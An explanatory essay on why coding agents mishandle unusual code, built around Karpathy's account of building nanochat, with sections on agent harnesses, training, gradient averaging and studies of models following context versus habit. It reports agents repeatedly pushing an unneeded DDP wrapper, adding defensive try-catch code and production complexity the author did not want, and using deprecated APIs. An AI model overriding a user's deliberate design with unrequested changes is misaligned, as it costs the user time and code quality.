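# Why coding agents struggle with unusual code, and what that says about research engineering

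## Coding agents, training data and unusual code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. AI laboratories use such agents to write some of the code that trains their next models, so people who forecast AI progress care about which kinds of code the agents handle well. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, reported that coding agents had been net unhelpful while he built nanochat, a small codebase for training a chatbot. He blamed much of this on how unusual its code was. Assessing his explanation requires some knowledge of how agents work and how training affects them, as well as a more precise definition of "unusual".

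### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file, so ordinary software around the model, called a harness, does that. Simon Willison describes the mechanism in *How coding agents work*. The harness starts the prompt with instructions and a list of tools, which are functions it will run on request, such as one that runs a terminal command. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text.

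Suppose a programmer asks for a training script to print how long each step takes. The model requests a search for the training loop, and the harness returns a file name. The model requests that file, then an edit to it, then a test run. If the script crashes, the harness adds the error message to the text, and the model's next request is usually a correction. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the programmer instead of another request. An agent like this can be simple. The one in the tutorial *A coding agent is six functions in a trenchcoat* has three tools (read a file, write a file, run a command) and a prompt of a few sentences, which instructs the model to read a file before editing it, run any relevant tests afterwards and keep going until the task is done.

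Willison (2025) called coding agents brute-force tools that can often iterate to a solution when they have a clear goal and a way to check progress towards it. Their success depends heavily on that check. A broken script prints an error that the model can act on, whereas a script that works but is written in a way the codebase's owner would never have chosen prints nothing unusual.

Autocomplete uses the same kind of model in a narrower way. The programmer puts the cursor where new code belongs and types a few characters, and the model suggests the next few lines, which the programmer can accept, change or ignore. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that someone working this way is still "very much the architect" of the code. Someone using an agent hands over part of that role. They write a sentence or two of English, and the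 model's output determines which files change, whether a new class appears and what happens to the old one. A programmer can reject a bad autocomplete suggestion at a glance, but an agent's bad structural choice may affect five files before anybody reads it.

### Two kinds of training

A model's tendencies come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. It reads public text, including code, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the actual next token, the loss for that token is −log *p*. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

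This procedure rewards a model for matching frequencies. Suppose line A follows a certain passage in 99 of 100 public scripts, line B follows it in the other one, and nothing earlier in the scripts indicates which is coming. The model then gets the lowest average loss by giving A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01. A model's training distribution is the range of code and tasks it trained on, with common kinds weighted more heavily than rare ones. Boilerplate, the routine code that appears in nearly the same form in many projects, has the most weight in that distribution. Pretraining makes the model remember common text, but by Karpathy's account to Patel it also gives the model general abilities, such as picking up a pattern that appears only in the prompt. An agent needs that ability to work on a private codebase.

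In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. In Karpathy's example, three out of a hundred attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, and training then raises the probability of every token in those three. He objects that this also reinforces every wrong turn taken on the way to a right answer. He describes the method as "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model has only a single number to learn from after a long piece of work.

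The method needs verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically, for example with tests or a measured loss. In *Verifiability*, an essay of November 2025, Karpathy sets three conditions: each attempt can start fresh, many attempts are practical, and an automatic process can reward each one. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that being able to check solutions to a task amounts to being able to build a training environment for it. He says programming benefits because good test cases replace the tedious work of reading code for errors. He adds that the check must closely track the quality of the solution. Tests do this for behaviour, but two programs that pass the same tests get the same score even if they differ in length, clarity and how well they suit the code around them. Laboratories may well score style by other means, but they can't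 score how well code suits one person's codebase as easily or exactly as they can score whether it passes tests.

### Context and prior

Context is the text available to a model while it works, including the prompt, the files it has read and the output of commands. Karpathy compares information in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and information in the context to working memory. He says a model will answer questions about a book roughly right from its weights alone, but will do much better with the relevant chapter in its context.

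Patel roughly estimated the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of weights for each training token. For each token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and a model may use little of what it stores, but they make it plausible that one file in the context can outweigh thousands of similar files in the training data.

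The context holds a limited number of tokens, and a long session fills it with old files and command output, so a harness has to manage what goes in. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) mentions strategies for this in Codex. The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so whatever an agent should know about a codebase must enter the context again each time. Either the agent reads the relevant files, or someone has written the information in an instruction file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that tells agents how to work in the codebase.

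A model's prior is what it would predict from training alone, before reading the code in its context. The prior and the context favour the same next line in a conventional project but different lines in an unconventional one, where the output depends on which has more influence.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar code

Off-distribution code is code unlike most of what the model trained on. Being off-distribution is a matter of degree and depends on the model, since code that is unusual to one model may be common in the training data of a model trained a year later. The term also covers three situations that call for different abilities.

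The mildest kind is an unfamiliar surface, meaning ordinary code with unexpected names or layout. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that produces such code from a well-known project. It splits the project's names into parts and replaces each part everywhere it occurs, so that Query becomes Ledger and Set becomes Suite.

```python
rows = QuerySet(model=Author).filter(active=True)     # published name
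rows = LedgerSuite(model=Author).filter(active=True)  # same class, new name
```

Python's own vocabulary and the names of outside libraries stay the same, and a translator restores the real names in the agent's commands, so the program behaves as before. A separate transformation shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file wherever Python allows it. A programmer who had never seen the original would find the altered version no harder to work on, apart from the odd names.

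An unusual design does a known job in an uncommon way. The example that matters most for nanochat concerns training on several GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Training computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss changes, and then moves each weight a small step the other way. To go faster, each of, say, eight GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different eighth of the data. Each therefore arrives at a different gradient. If every GPU applied its own, the eight copies would drift apart into eight different models, each of which had learned from an eighth of the data. So the GPUs exchange gradients and all of them apply the average:

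*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈) / 8

where *w* stands for the weights, *η* for the step size and *g*ₖ for the gradient on GPU number *k*. With equal shares of data, the average equals the gradient that one enormous GPU would have computed on all of it (so long as the loss is itself an average over the data). Copies that start identical and apply identical steps stay identical.

Most researchers write such code in PyTorch, whose standard wrapper for training on several GPUs is DistributedDataParallel (DDP). According to PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel*, DDP copies the starting weights to every GPU, then averages the gradients during the backward pass, the stage that computes them. The averaging can also happen later, as long as it happens before the weights change.

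```python
# common: the wrapper averages gradients during backward()
model = DistributedDataParallel(model)
model(batch).backward()
optimizer.step()

# uncommon: no wrapper, so each GPU still has its own gradient here
model(batch).backward()
optimizer.step()   # averages across GPUs, then updates the weights
```

nanochat takes the uncommon route. There are respectable reasons to do so; for instance, a hand-written step can divide the weights among the GPUs, so that each computes updates only for its own share and then sends the results to the others. Nor is averaging by hand obscure. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Averaging Gradients in DistributedDataParallel*, a user was puzzled to find both a short hand-written averaging function and the DDP wrapper in the library's documentation. An agent that meets the second version above has to notice that the averaging happens inside `optimizer.step()`.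 If it misses that, the missing wrapper looks like a serious bug.

A new idea has nothing like it in print. Any example is necessarily a former one. Muon, an optimizer (the part of a training program that turns gradients into weight changes) that Keller Jordan and others released in 2024, will do:

```python
buf = 0.95 * buf + grad            # running blend of recent gradients
update = nearest_orthogonal(buf)   # the new line
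weight -= lr * update
```

The middle line replaces the proposed change with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which turns vectors without stretching them. Related methods existed before Muon, but a model trained before 2024 would have had little reason to expect that line and no example of when it helps. Many public projects now contain it, so for a recent model it is a standard technique.

A search of public code would distinguish fairly well between an unfamiliar surface, an unusual design and a new idea. It would find the same program under other names in the first case, a different program that does the same job in the second, and neither in the third. The boundaries are not sharp, though. Chen and colleagues also rewrite the code around a bug into an equivalent form, which falls somewhere between a change of surface and a change of design.

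### What research engineering consists of

Research engineering means writing and running the code for machine-learning research. It has four steps, which the Muon optimizer can illustrate. The first is implementing a specified idea, in this case turning a formula for the nearest orthogonal matrix into a function that runs fast on a GPU. This step is close to an ideal verifiable task because a test can compare the function's output with the known answer.

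Fitting the idea into an existing codebase is a separate job. Muon suits weights that form a matrix, but according to its documentation it should not be used on a model's first and last layers, so the codebase needs two optimizers and a rule for which weights each one handles. If the project averages gradients inside the optimizer, the new one must do that too. Karpathy made the same distinction when Patel asked why agents failed at techniques that anyone could look up. He said they knew the technique but not how to integrate it into a particular repository. Tests catch some integration mistakes, such as a crash or copies of the model that drift apart, but they rarely catch code that fits the codebase poorly.

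Someone then has to choose experiments: which step size to try, on how large a model, for how long, and what to leave out. Each experiment costs money. Willison, in *nanochat*, reported that a machine with eight suitable GPUs rented for about $24 an hour in October 2025, so a three-hour run cost roughly $70. Reinforcement learning can use thousands of attempts at a coding exercise, but at this price few people would pay for that many attempts at one research question.

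The last step, judging results, takes more than reading off a number. The README of *nanochat* has a leaderboard of the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Entries from early 2026 list the hours, the validation loss (prediction error on text held out from training; lower is better) and the score on a benchmark called CORE (higher is better; GPT-2 scores 0.2565).

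| Change | Hours | Validation loss | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 24 layers | 3.04 | 0.74833 | 0.2585 |
| 26 layers, 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | 0.74504 | 0.2578 |
| Larger batch of data per step | 2.76 | 0.74645 | 0.2602 |

All three entries beat GPT-2, and each is faster than the one before, so each counts as progress on the leaderboard. However, the 26-layer model has the best loss and the worst CORE score. The 0.0007 gap in CORE may be chance variation between runs. That entry also changed both the depth and the arithmetic, so it is unclear from the table which change saved the time. An engineer can pay for more runs to find out, or decide that the answer is not worth $70.

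## What Karpathy reported from building nanochat

Karpathy released nanochat in mid-October 2025 as teaching material for his education company, Eureka Labs. In *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, Goldman (2025) presented it as a way for anyone with a single GPU server to make their own small ChatGPT. The code trains a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), pretrains a model, trains it further on conversations, optionally applies reinforcement learning, evaluates the result and serves it on a web page.

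Willison put *nanochat* at around 8,000 lines when it came out. A README from later that month lists 8,304 lines in 44 files, about 86% of it Python and most of the rest HTML, Rust and shell scripts. In the README's example run, which took 3 hours 51 minutes, the model scored 0.2219 on CORE, below GPT-2's score. It solved 4.6% of a set of school maths problems before reinforcement learning and 7.6% after. Karpathy compares talking to the model to talking to a kindergartener.

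Karpathy meant people to read the code as much as run it. He told Patel that a learner should put it on the right-hand monitor and rebuild it from scratch on the left, looking but never copying. The README promises no "giant configuration objects, model factories, or if-then-else monsters". A change that works could therefore still make nanochat worse by making the code harder to read.

### The post and the interview

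When someone asked online how much of the code he had written by hand, Karpathy replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex as agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly, he said, because the repository was "too far off the data distribution". Gizmodo covered the reply because Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" for leaving the writing of code to AI tools.

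He gave a fuller account in his interview with Patel, recorded a day or two after the release. He had built the repository over "a bit more than a month". He placed himself between people who reject language models altogether, which he thought was probably a mistake by then, and people who type a request and let an agent do the work. He wrote much of the code from scratch and let autocomplete finish what he had started, correcting it when it was wrong. He would use agents mainly for boilerplate and for code that is very common on the internet. He called nanochat "intellectually intense" code that had to be arranged precisely, and said few people had structured such code the way he had.

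His explanation changed a little between the post and the interview. The post suggests that the models had seen too little code like nanochat. In the interview he said they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things on the Internet". Both may be true, but they predict different failures. A model with too few examples should struggle, while one that remembers the usual way too strongly should write competent code for a more ordinary program. The example he gave Patel is of the second kind.

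### The missing container

Karpathy's main example was DDP, a PyTorch wrapper that he left out because nanochat's optimizer averages the gradients itself. He said he didn't need it, but the models "were very concerned" and kept trying to get him to use it.

An example with two GPUs and one weight is enough to check who was right. Suppose the weight starts at 1 on both GPUs, the step size is 0.1, and the local gradient is 2 on one GPU and 4 on the other.

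| Setup | Gradients after the backward pass | Gradient used for the update | New weight | Rounds of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP container, ordinary optimizer | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0.7 on both | 1 |
| nanochat's optimizer, no container | 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.7 on both | 1 |
| nanochat's optimizer inside the container | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0.7 on both | 2 |
| Ordinary optimizer, no container | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 |

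The last row shows the bug an agent would suspect if it had read the training script but not the optimizer, with the copies of the model differing after one step. The third row shows what the agents' advice would have produced. The numbers are still correct, since the average of 3 and 3 is 3, so a test that compared the resulting weights would pass.

It would take extra time, though. Let *D* be the total size of the gradients and *N* the number of GPUs. To average gradients in the usual ring arrangement, DDP has each GPU send 2*D*(*N* − 1)/*N*. nanochat sends the same amount in two steps. In the first, a reduce-scatter, each GPU sends *D*(*N* − 1)/*N* and receives the averaged gradients for only its own share of the weights. In the second, an all-gather, each GPU sends its updated weights to the rest, which adds another *D*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Using the DDP container with nanochat's optimizer would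 therefore double the traffic, from 1.75*D* to 3.5*D* per GPU on eight GPUs.

The repository's optimizer code matches Karpathy's description. Its class for running Muon on several GPUs opens with a comment that it "Performs its own distributed synchronization", and the step looks like this once simplified:

```python
my_grads = reduce_scatter(all_grads, op=AVG)  # averages for the matrices I own
update(my_matrices, my_grads)                 # only the owner runs Muon on them
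all_gather(my_matrices)                       # everyone receives the new weights
```

The code assigns each matrix to one GPU, in rotation, because Muon has to orthogonalize the update to a matrix as a whole. The first and last layers use AdamW, a standard optimizer that treats every number separately, so the code cuts each of their weight tables into one strip per GPU. Both versions average the gradients before changing any weights, which is necessary for correctness.

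The DDP container does have advantages. *Why do I need to use DDP when I can just use torch.distributed?*, a post on PyTorch's forum, proposed replacing it with a three-line loop that averages one gradient at a time. A later edit to the post explained that DDP is faster because it collects gradients into buckets instead of sending them singly. DDP also sends gradients during the backward pass, whereas nanochat waits for that pass to finish, then starts all its exchanges at once and does other work while they complete. In return, each GPU in nanochat stores the optimizer's running averages for only its own share of the weights.

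None of this was new in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Layer-wise distributed optimizer* describes the same sequence of reduce-scatter, local update and all-gather, with a variant for optimizers like Muon. Comments in nanochat's files credit modded-nanoGPT, a public project where people race to train a small model, for the AdamW version and for many of the ideas in the Muon one. Karpathy told Patel that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". In his best example, though, other people had already published code of the same design, but far less of it than code using the container.

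The training script may also have encouraged the mistake. In the copy of *base_train.py* that drixo uploaded to Hugging Face, the variables that describe the GPUs are called `ddp`, `ddp_rank` and `ddp_world_size`. Karpathy's earlier project, nanoGPT, used such names too, but its script also wrapped the model in the container, right after a line reading `if ddp:`. So nanochat's script has the familiar names without the container that went with them. Karpathy didn't mention this, and nobody has reported whether renaming the variables would have helped.

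The container would have changed the results in one respect. After the backward pass and before the optimizer's step, the script clips gradients, which means shrinking any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit (1.0 here) so that one odd batch of data can't change the weights too much. With the container, the script would clip the averaged gradient. Without it, each GPU clips its own gradient before the averaging. Suppose there is a single weight, and two GPUs compute gradients of 2 and −4 for it. The average is −1, which is within the limit, so with the container the weight moves. Without it, the GPUs clip their gradients to 1 and −1, the average is 0, and the weight stays where it is. Real gradients from random shares of data rarely differ that much, and the order of clipping may not matter to nanochat. It would still have been a valid objection for an agent to raise, but in Karpathy's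 telling, the objection was to the missing container itself.

*Hermes Debug*, a blog post labelled as AI-generated, summarizes the log of an agent that later worked out the same code while setting up nanochat to train on the processors of two ordinary computers. The agent searched the repository for DistributedDataParallel, found no use of it, and traced the gradient averaging to the optimizer. This suggests that a plain text search was enough to avoid the confusion. It is weak evidence, though, because a language model wrote the summary and its judgement is shaky in places. For example, it treats a rise in speed from 45 to 89 tokens a second on two processes as proof that the gradients were being synchronized, but two copies that never exchanged anything would also process twice as many tokens.

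### The other complaints

Karpathy also reported, more briefly, that the agents kept spoiling the code's style. They wrapped code in try-catch statements, which intercept errors so the program can keep running, and "kept trying to make a production code base" when he was content to rely on assumptions. They made the code longer and more complex, misread it, and several times used deprecated APIs, which are library functions that newer ones have replaced.

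The uploaded training script shows the style he was defending. Its settings are plain variables at the top of the file. To let a user override them from the command line, the next lines read in a second file and execute it, under a comment that ends in "lol". A reviewer at a company would probably ask for a settings object with validation. The script contains no try-catch statements at all, and it checks its assumptions by stopping:

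```python
# nanochat: stop at once if the batch can't be divided evenly
assert total_batch_size % world_tokens_per_fwdbwd == 0

# a defensive version, invented for illustration: warn and carry on
try:
    grad_accum_steps = split_batch(total_batch_size)
except ValueError:
    logger.warning("Uneven batch, using default")
    grad_accum_steps = 1
```

The defensive version suits a web service that has to stay up whatever users type. In a training run on rented GPUs it is worse than a crash, because the run would continue for hours with a batch size nobody chose, and the only sign would be a line in a log.

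Calling deprecated functions is a different kind of mistake, because it is wrong by anyone's standard. Karpathy didn't say which functions he meant. A typical case in PyTorch is the function that switches on low-precision arithmetic, which moved from `torch.cuda.amp.autocast` to `torch.amp.autocast`. nanochat uses the new name, but several years of public code use the old one, so most of the training examples are out of date. An agent can often find the mistake by running the code and reading the warning.

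### Where agents did help

Karpathy did use agents to write some of nanochat. He told Patel that he had partly vibe-coded the report generator, which collects the settings and scores from each stage of the pipeline into a "report card" with a summary table at the end. He described this code as closer to boilerplate and not mission-critical. A mistake in it would affect the report but not the model.

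The other case was the tokenizer, which he was rewriting in Rust, a language that runs much faster than Python. A program that trains a tokenizer starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), counts every adjacent pair in the text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. In "ababcab" the pair "ab" occurs three times and every other pair once, so the first merge turns the text into four tokens: ab, ab, c, ab. The program repeats this until it has as many tokens as it needs, which takes a lot of counting on a large text. According to burtenshaw, in *Tokenizer Thread*, nanochat's tokenizer trains on roughly the first two billion characters of the pretraining data, using Rust code called from Python.

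Karpathy was fairly new to Rust and let an agent write some of it. He felt safe doing this because he had tests and a Python version he fully understood. Given a rule for breaking ties, the sequence of merges depends only on the text, so a correct Rust version must produce the same merges as the Python one. He also pointed out that there is a lot of Rust code online and that the models are good at it.

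The two successes and the DDP failure differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of unusual code. The tokenizer had an exact check, and the report generator hardly needed one. Karpathy was also still learning Rust, while he has strong and well-founded opinions about PyTorch, so he would notice more faults in an agent's PyTorch even if its work in both languages were equally good.

### Pointing and describing

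Karpathy also objected to agents because he found it annoying to type out what he wanted in English. With autocomplete, he could usually just point to the place in the code and type a few letters, which he called a "very high information bandwidth" way to specify his intent.

The arithmetic supports Karpathy, at least for small edits. Putting the cursor on one of 8,304 lines takes a second or two and conveys about 13 bits of information. It also settles questions that an English request leaves open, such as which file to change and whether to add a function. A sentence precise enough to settle them all might be longer than the code. The advantage shrinks as the change grows. A programmer can't point to the place for a report generator that doesn't exist yet, but can ask for two hundred lines of it in a single English sentence.

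Karpathy was more positive about using a model as a consultant. When he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste the entire repository into GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and ask it questions. He called it "the oracle" and said the answers were often "surprisingly good compared to what existed a year ago". The README recommends the same practice to users and gives the project's length as about 83,000 tokens, small enough to fit in one prompt.

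GPT-5 Pro had the optimizer file in its context along with everything else, whereas an agent sees only the files it opens. Some of the trouble over the container may have come from an agent that had not yet read the optimizer. Karpathy's remark that the agents "couldn't get past that" suggests a more persistent problem, but he didn't say whether he had told them about his own routine, or whether GPT-5 Pro ever suggested the container too. GPT-5 Pro also had an easier job, because it answered questions while Karpathy did the editing, so its answers could not damage his design.

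### Weighing the report

An agent is "net unhelpful" if writing the request, reading the result and repairing it takes longer than writing the code by hand. Karpathy writes this particular kind of code very fast, so agents had less time to save him, and his standard for an acceptable result was higher than most projects need, so their code needed more repair. A graduate student adding an experiment to somebody else's training script might have found the same agents useful in the same month.

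He also had only a few attempts to go on. He published no prompts, transcripts or timings, and he hasn't said whether the repository had an instruction file that explained the missing container. He named the tools but not the model versions. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 within the month or so of his work, so trials in the first and last weeks could have used different models.

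Still, Karpathy was well placed to judge whether the agents had understood his intent. He had no obvious reason to disparage them, since he had popularized a way of working that depends on them and told Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily. His main example also holds up. The code shows why the container was unnecessary, and the agents' advice would have slowed training. I would trust the report as a description of what happened to him that autumn, though his reports from January 2026 onwards differ sharply.

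Karpathy's explanation of the agents' trouble is much less secure than his description of it. He qualified the explanation with "possibly" in the post but stated it more firmly in the interview, where he agreed with Patel that the weakness was part of the reason he expected AI progress to take longer than many forecasts allow. He had not compared the agents on versions of nanochat with and without the container, so he could not tell how much of the trouble came from the code being unusual. Some of the unusual code was also not deliberate. In the AdamW file, one line creates an array that the next lines discard, and an agent would have been right to delete that line, which has the comment "TODO is this bug?" beside it.

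## Why models fall back on common patterns

The agents Karpathy tried kept writing the usual code, even though an agent that has opened nanochat's optimizer has the exact text in its context. He described a model's weights as a "hazy recollection" of its training and its context as a working memory. If that is right, the context should influence the output more than the weights do.

Karpathy told Patel that the knowledge models pick up in pretraining was probably holding them back, because they sometimes relied on it too much. He said that with less of it, they might do better "off the data manifold", meaning away from the kinds of text found on the internet. He hoped researchers would learn to remove some of the knowledge and keep the general problem-solving ability, which he called the cognitive core.

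### The habit in odds

Probability theory gives "relying too much" a more exact meaning. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1 in 100 public multi-GPU training scripts averages gradients by hand and the other 99 use the standard wrapper. Before reading anything, the odds that a given project has its own averaging routine are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

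odds after = odds before × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the routine is custom)

Suppose 1 in 100 projects uses a custom routine, and the agent opens the training script and finds no wrapper where one would normally be. If a missing wrapper is 20 times as likely in a project with a custom routine as in one with the usual design, the odds of a custom routine become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The usual design is still the better bet, even though the agent has read the relevant script and weighed the evidence correctly.

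| Evidence in the context | Times likelier if custom | Odds | Probability of a custom routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| No wrapper in the script | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two independent clues of that strength | 400 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| The routine itself | 2,000 | 2,000 to 99 | 95% |

A pattern's rarity matters as much as the evidence for it. If only 1 script in 10,000 averaged gradients by hand, even evidence favoring that pattern 2,000 to 1 would leave its probability at 17%.

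A coding agent generates code one token at a time. Suppose it has just written the line that creates the model, and it assigns a 17% probability to a custom routine and the rest to a wrapper. If the software always takes the most likely token, the agent adds the wrapper every time. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the agent adds the wrapper about five times in six. Once the wrapper's name is in the file, it is part of the context, and the agent tends to write code that fits it, such as an import at the top and changes wherever other code has to reach inside the wrapper. One doubtful choice can therefore produce a consistent patch in the wrong style. The risk grows when the agent faces the choice repeatedly. With sampling, an agent that assigned the custom routine a 95% probability and faced the choice ten separate times would still have about a 40% chance of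 adding the wrapper at least once.

The example leaves out a lot. An agent can only use evidence from files it has opened, and some of that evidence may favour the usual design, as nanochat's `ddp` variable names probably did. If such names are a third as likely in a project with a custom routine as in one with the usual design, the 17% probability of a custom routine falls to about 6%.

The figure of 2,000 is also too low. Very few projects call a working gradient-averaging routine at every step and also rely on the wrapper, so reading that routine should be close to conclusive evidence that the wrapper isn't needed. If an agent reads it and still adds the wrapper, either its network gives the file too little weight or its output depends on something besides its reading of the code. Training can favour the common answer to "What belongs on this line?" even in a model that would correctly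 answer "Does this project average gradients by hand?"

### How closely models follow the arithmetic

Nobody knows the true prior of a commercial model, so nobody can say how far it departs from the ideal. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on text puzzles they wrote themselves. In these puzzles, a locked chest blocks the exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure looks the same, so a failed key may mean bad luck or a changed lock.

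If the lock has changed in 5% of games, the starting odds of a changed lock are 1 to 19. The key always fails on a changed lock and fails one time in five on a normal one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 5. The probability of a changed lock rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The researchers trained models of about 10 million weights on 9 million games played by a script that switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

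So ordinary next-token training can teach a network to weigh habit against evidence almost perfectly, at least when the training text shows somebody doing so. Accuracy did depend on exposure, and for rules that appeared in only 900 games, the models' probabilities changed too little after each failure. This is evidence against the simple idea that a model is slowest to abandon the patterns it has seen most, though in this corpus more games with a rule also meant more examples of abandoning it. Public code, by contrast, may well contain thousands of scripts that use the wrapper and few that show when to leave it out.

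### When the documentation contradicts the training data

This conflict arises naturally with software libraries, because their functions change after a model's training ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes from popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. In 45 cases the library had dropped or deprecated a function and recommended another, as when SciPy removed its `histogram` and pointed users to NumPy's. In 128 the function's name, arguments or output had changed, and in 97 the function was new. The researchers chose eleven models whose knowledge cutoff, the latest date their training text covers, fell before these versions came out, so the models were unlikely to have seen the changes. Ten were open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion weights, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

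Each prompt described the change in a sentence or so and asked for a short working example. Some prompts added the function's full documentation, and some also told the model to reason first and then check its answer against the documentation. A language model judged whether the code used the change at all, agreeing with human labels 91% of the time on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the code that passed, using the exact library version. The first two results columns are averages that weight the three kinds of change equally. The last is calculated from the published counts summed over all 2,970 attempts.

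| What the prompt contained | Used the change at all | Ran, among those | Used it and ran, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| Same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

Going from the first row to the second is like going from a clue to the routine itself. For dropped functions, the share of answers that used the replacement rose from about 59% to 95% when the prompt included the documentation. For CodeLlama-13B, it rose from 16% to 89%.

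Changed functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58% of the examples that used the change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a function that keeps its name but changes its arguments creates a stronger conflict than one that disappears. This fits with the fact that a familiar name in the prompt makes the familiar usage more likely. In their clearest case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for a new NumPy function, `unique_values`, and instructions to check the result, but it called the old `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

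The share of failures caused by habit is harder to determine. Even with documentation and a self-check, 195 answers ignored the change. About 56 of those used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one, which is 2% of all attempts. Another 82 left the change out. If habit caused all of those too, the total would still be under 5%. A further 781 answers used the change but failed to run. Nearly half of these failed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors, and about a quarter failed because of wrong arguments. The wrong arguments may come from remembered signatures, or from small models making such mistakes with any function. The experiment had no comparison set of unchanged functions, which would have helped to distinguish the two.

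These models are also well behind current ones, and they wrote a single answer without being able to run it and fix the errors, as a coding agent can. Agents face a more worrying problem when code written out of old habit still runs, as the wrapper would have in nanochat.

Earlier work supports this. Ashik and colleagues report that Chong Wang and colleagues (2025) found deprecated calls in 25% to 38% of model completions across eight Python libraries. The best models scored 48% to 51% on GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models can write code for a stated library version.

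Outside programming, whether models follow the context or what they learned in training depends on how clear the evidence is. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models accepted coherent text that contradicted what they had learned but resisted mixed evidence, especially on popular facts. A repository with familiar variable names and an unfamiliar design is mixed evidence in this sense. In a 2026 study they also cite, Manjie Xu and colleagues changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict everyday physics, and language models kept acting on the familiar rules. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models can also make the opposite error and trust their context too much. A model with its knowledge stripped out, as Karpathy proposed, might be more prone to that error.

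### Habits from reinforcement learning

Models pick up habits in later training as well as in pretraining. In a review of 2025 that Willison quotes, Karpathy described reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks as the "de facto new major stage" of training. This stage can strengthen or break a model's habits.

The puzzle experiment used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one attempt in four succeeds. The average is 0.25, so training makes the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failure less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training doesn't directly reinforce an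 action that never appears in a successful attempt, even if it would have been a good choice.

Where the models already took the right action fairly often, reinforcement learning made them take it more often. For the lock that changes in 5% of games, trying the key again is the better bet after one failure, and the hammer is better after two. Training cut the probability of using the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. So training didn't make the models keep trying the key just because it usually works.

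The researchers then made the right action rare by having the scripted player switch in time less often. When a timely switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. The model kept earning rewards with the key, and the hammer almost never won during training.

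The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn the switch. Around 35 such groups gave a run an even chance, 10 gave it a one-in-ten chance and 80 gave it nine in ten. A standard run had 102,400 attempts in groups of four, so 35 groups was only about 0.14% of the total. Whether the switch was too rare to learn therefore depended on the amount of training. At a rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

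The runs that learned to switch tools after the default failed usually learned to do so for all nine tested rules at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of using that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The models had apparently learned a general skill. Practice on a few thousand repositories might similarly teach a coding agent to look for a project's own routine before adding a standard one, even if none of those repositories resembled nanochat.

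Practice would teach that only if the score depended on it. A test of nanochat's weights would reward the versions with and without the wrapper equally, so it would not favor the less common one. A score that included speed could distinguish them. Scoring may also encourage defensive code, which is a related problem.

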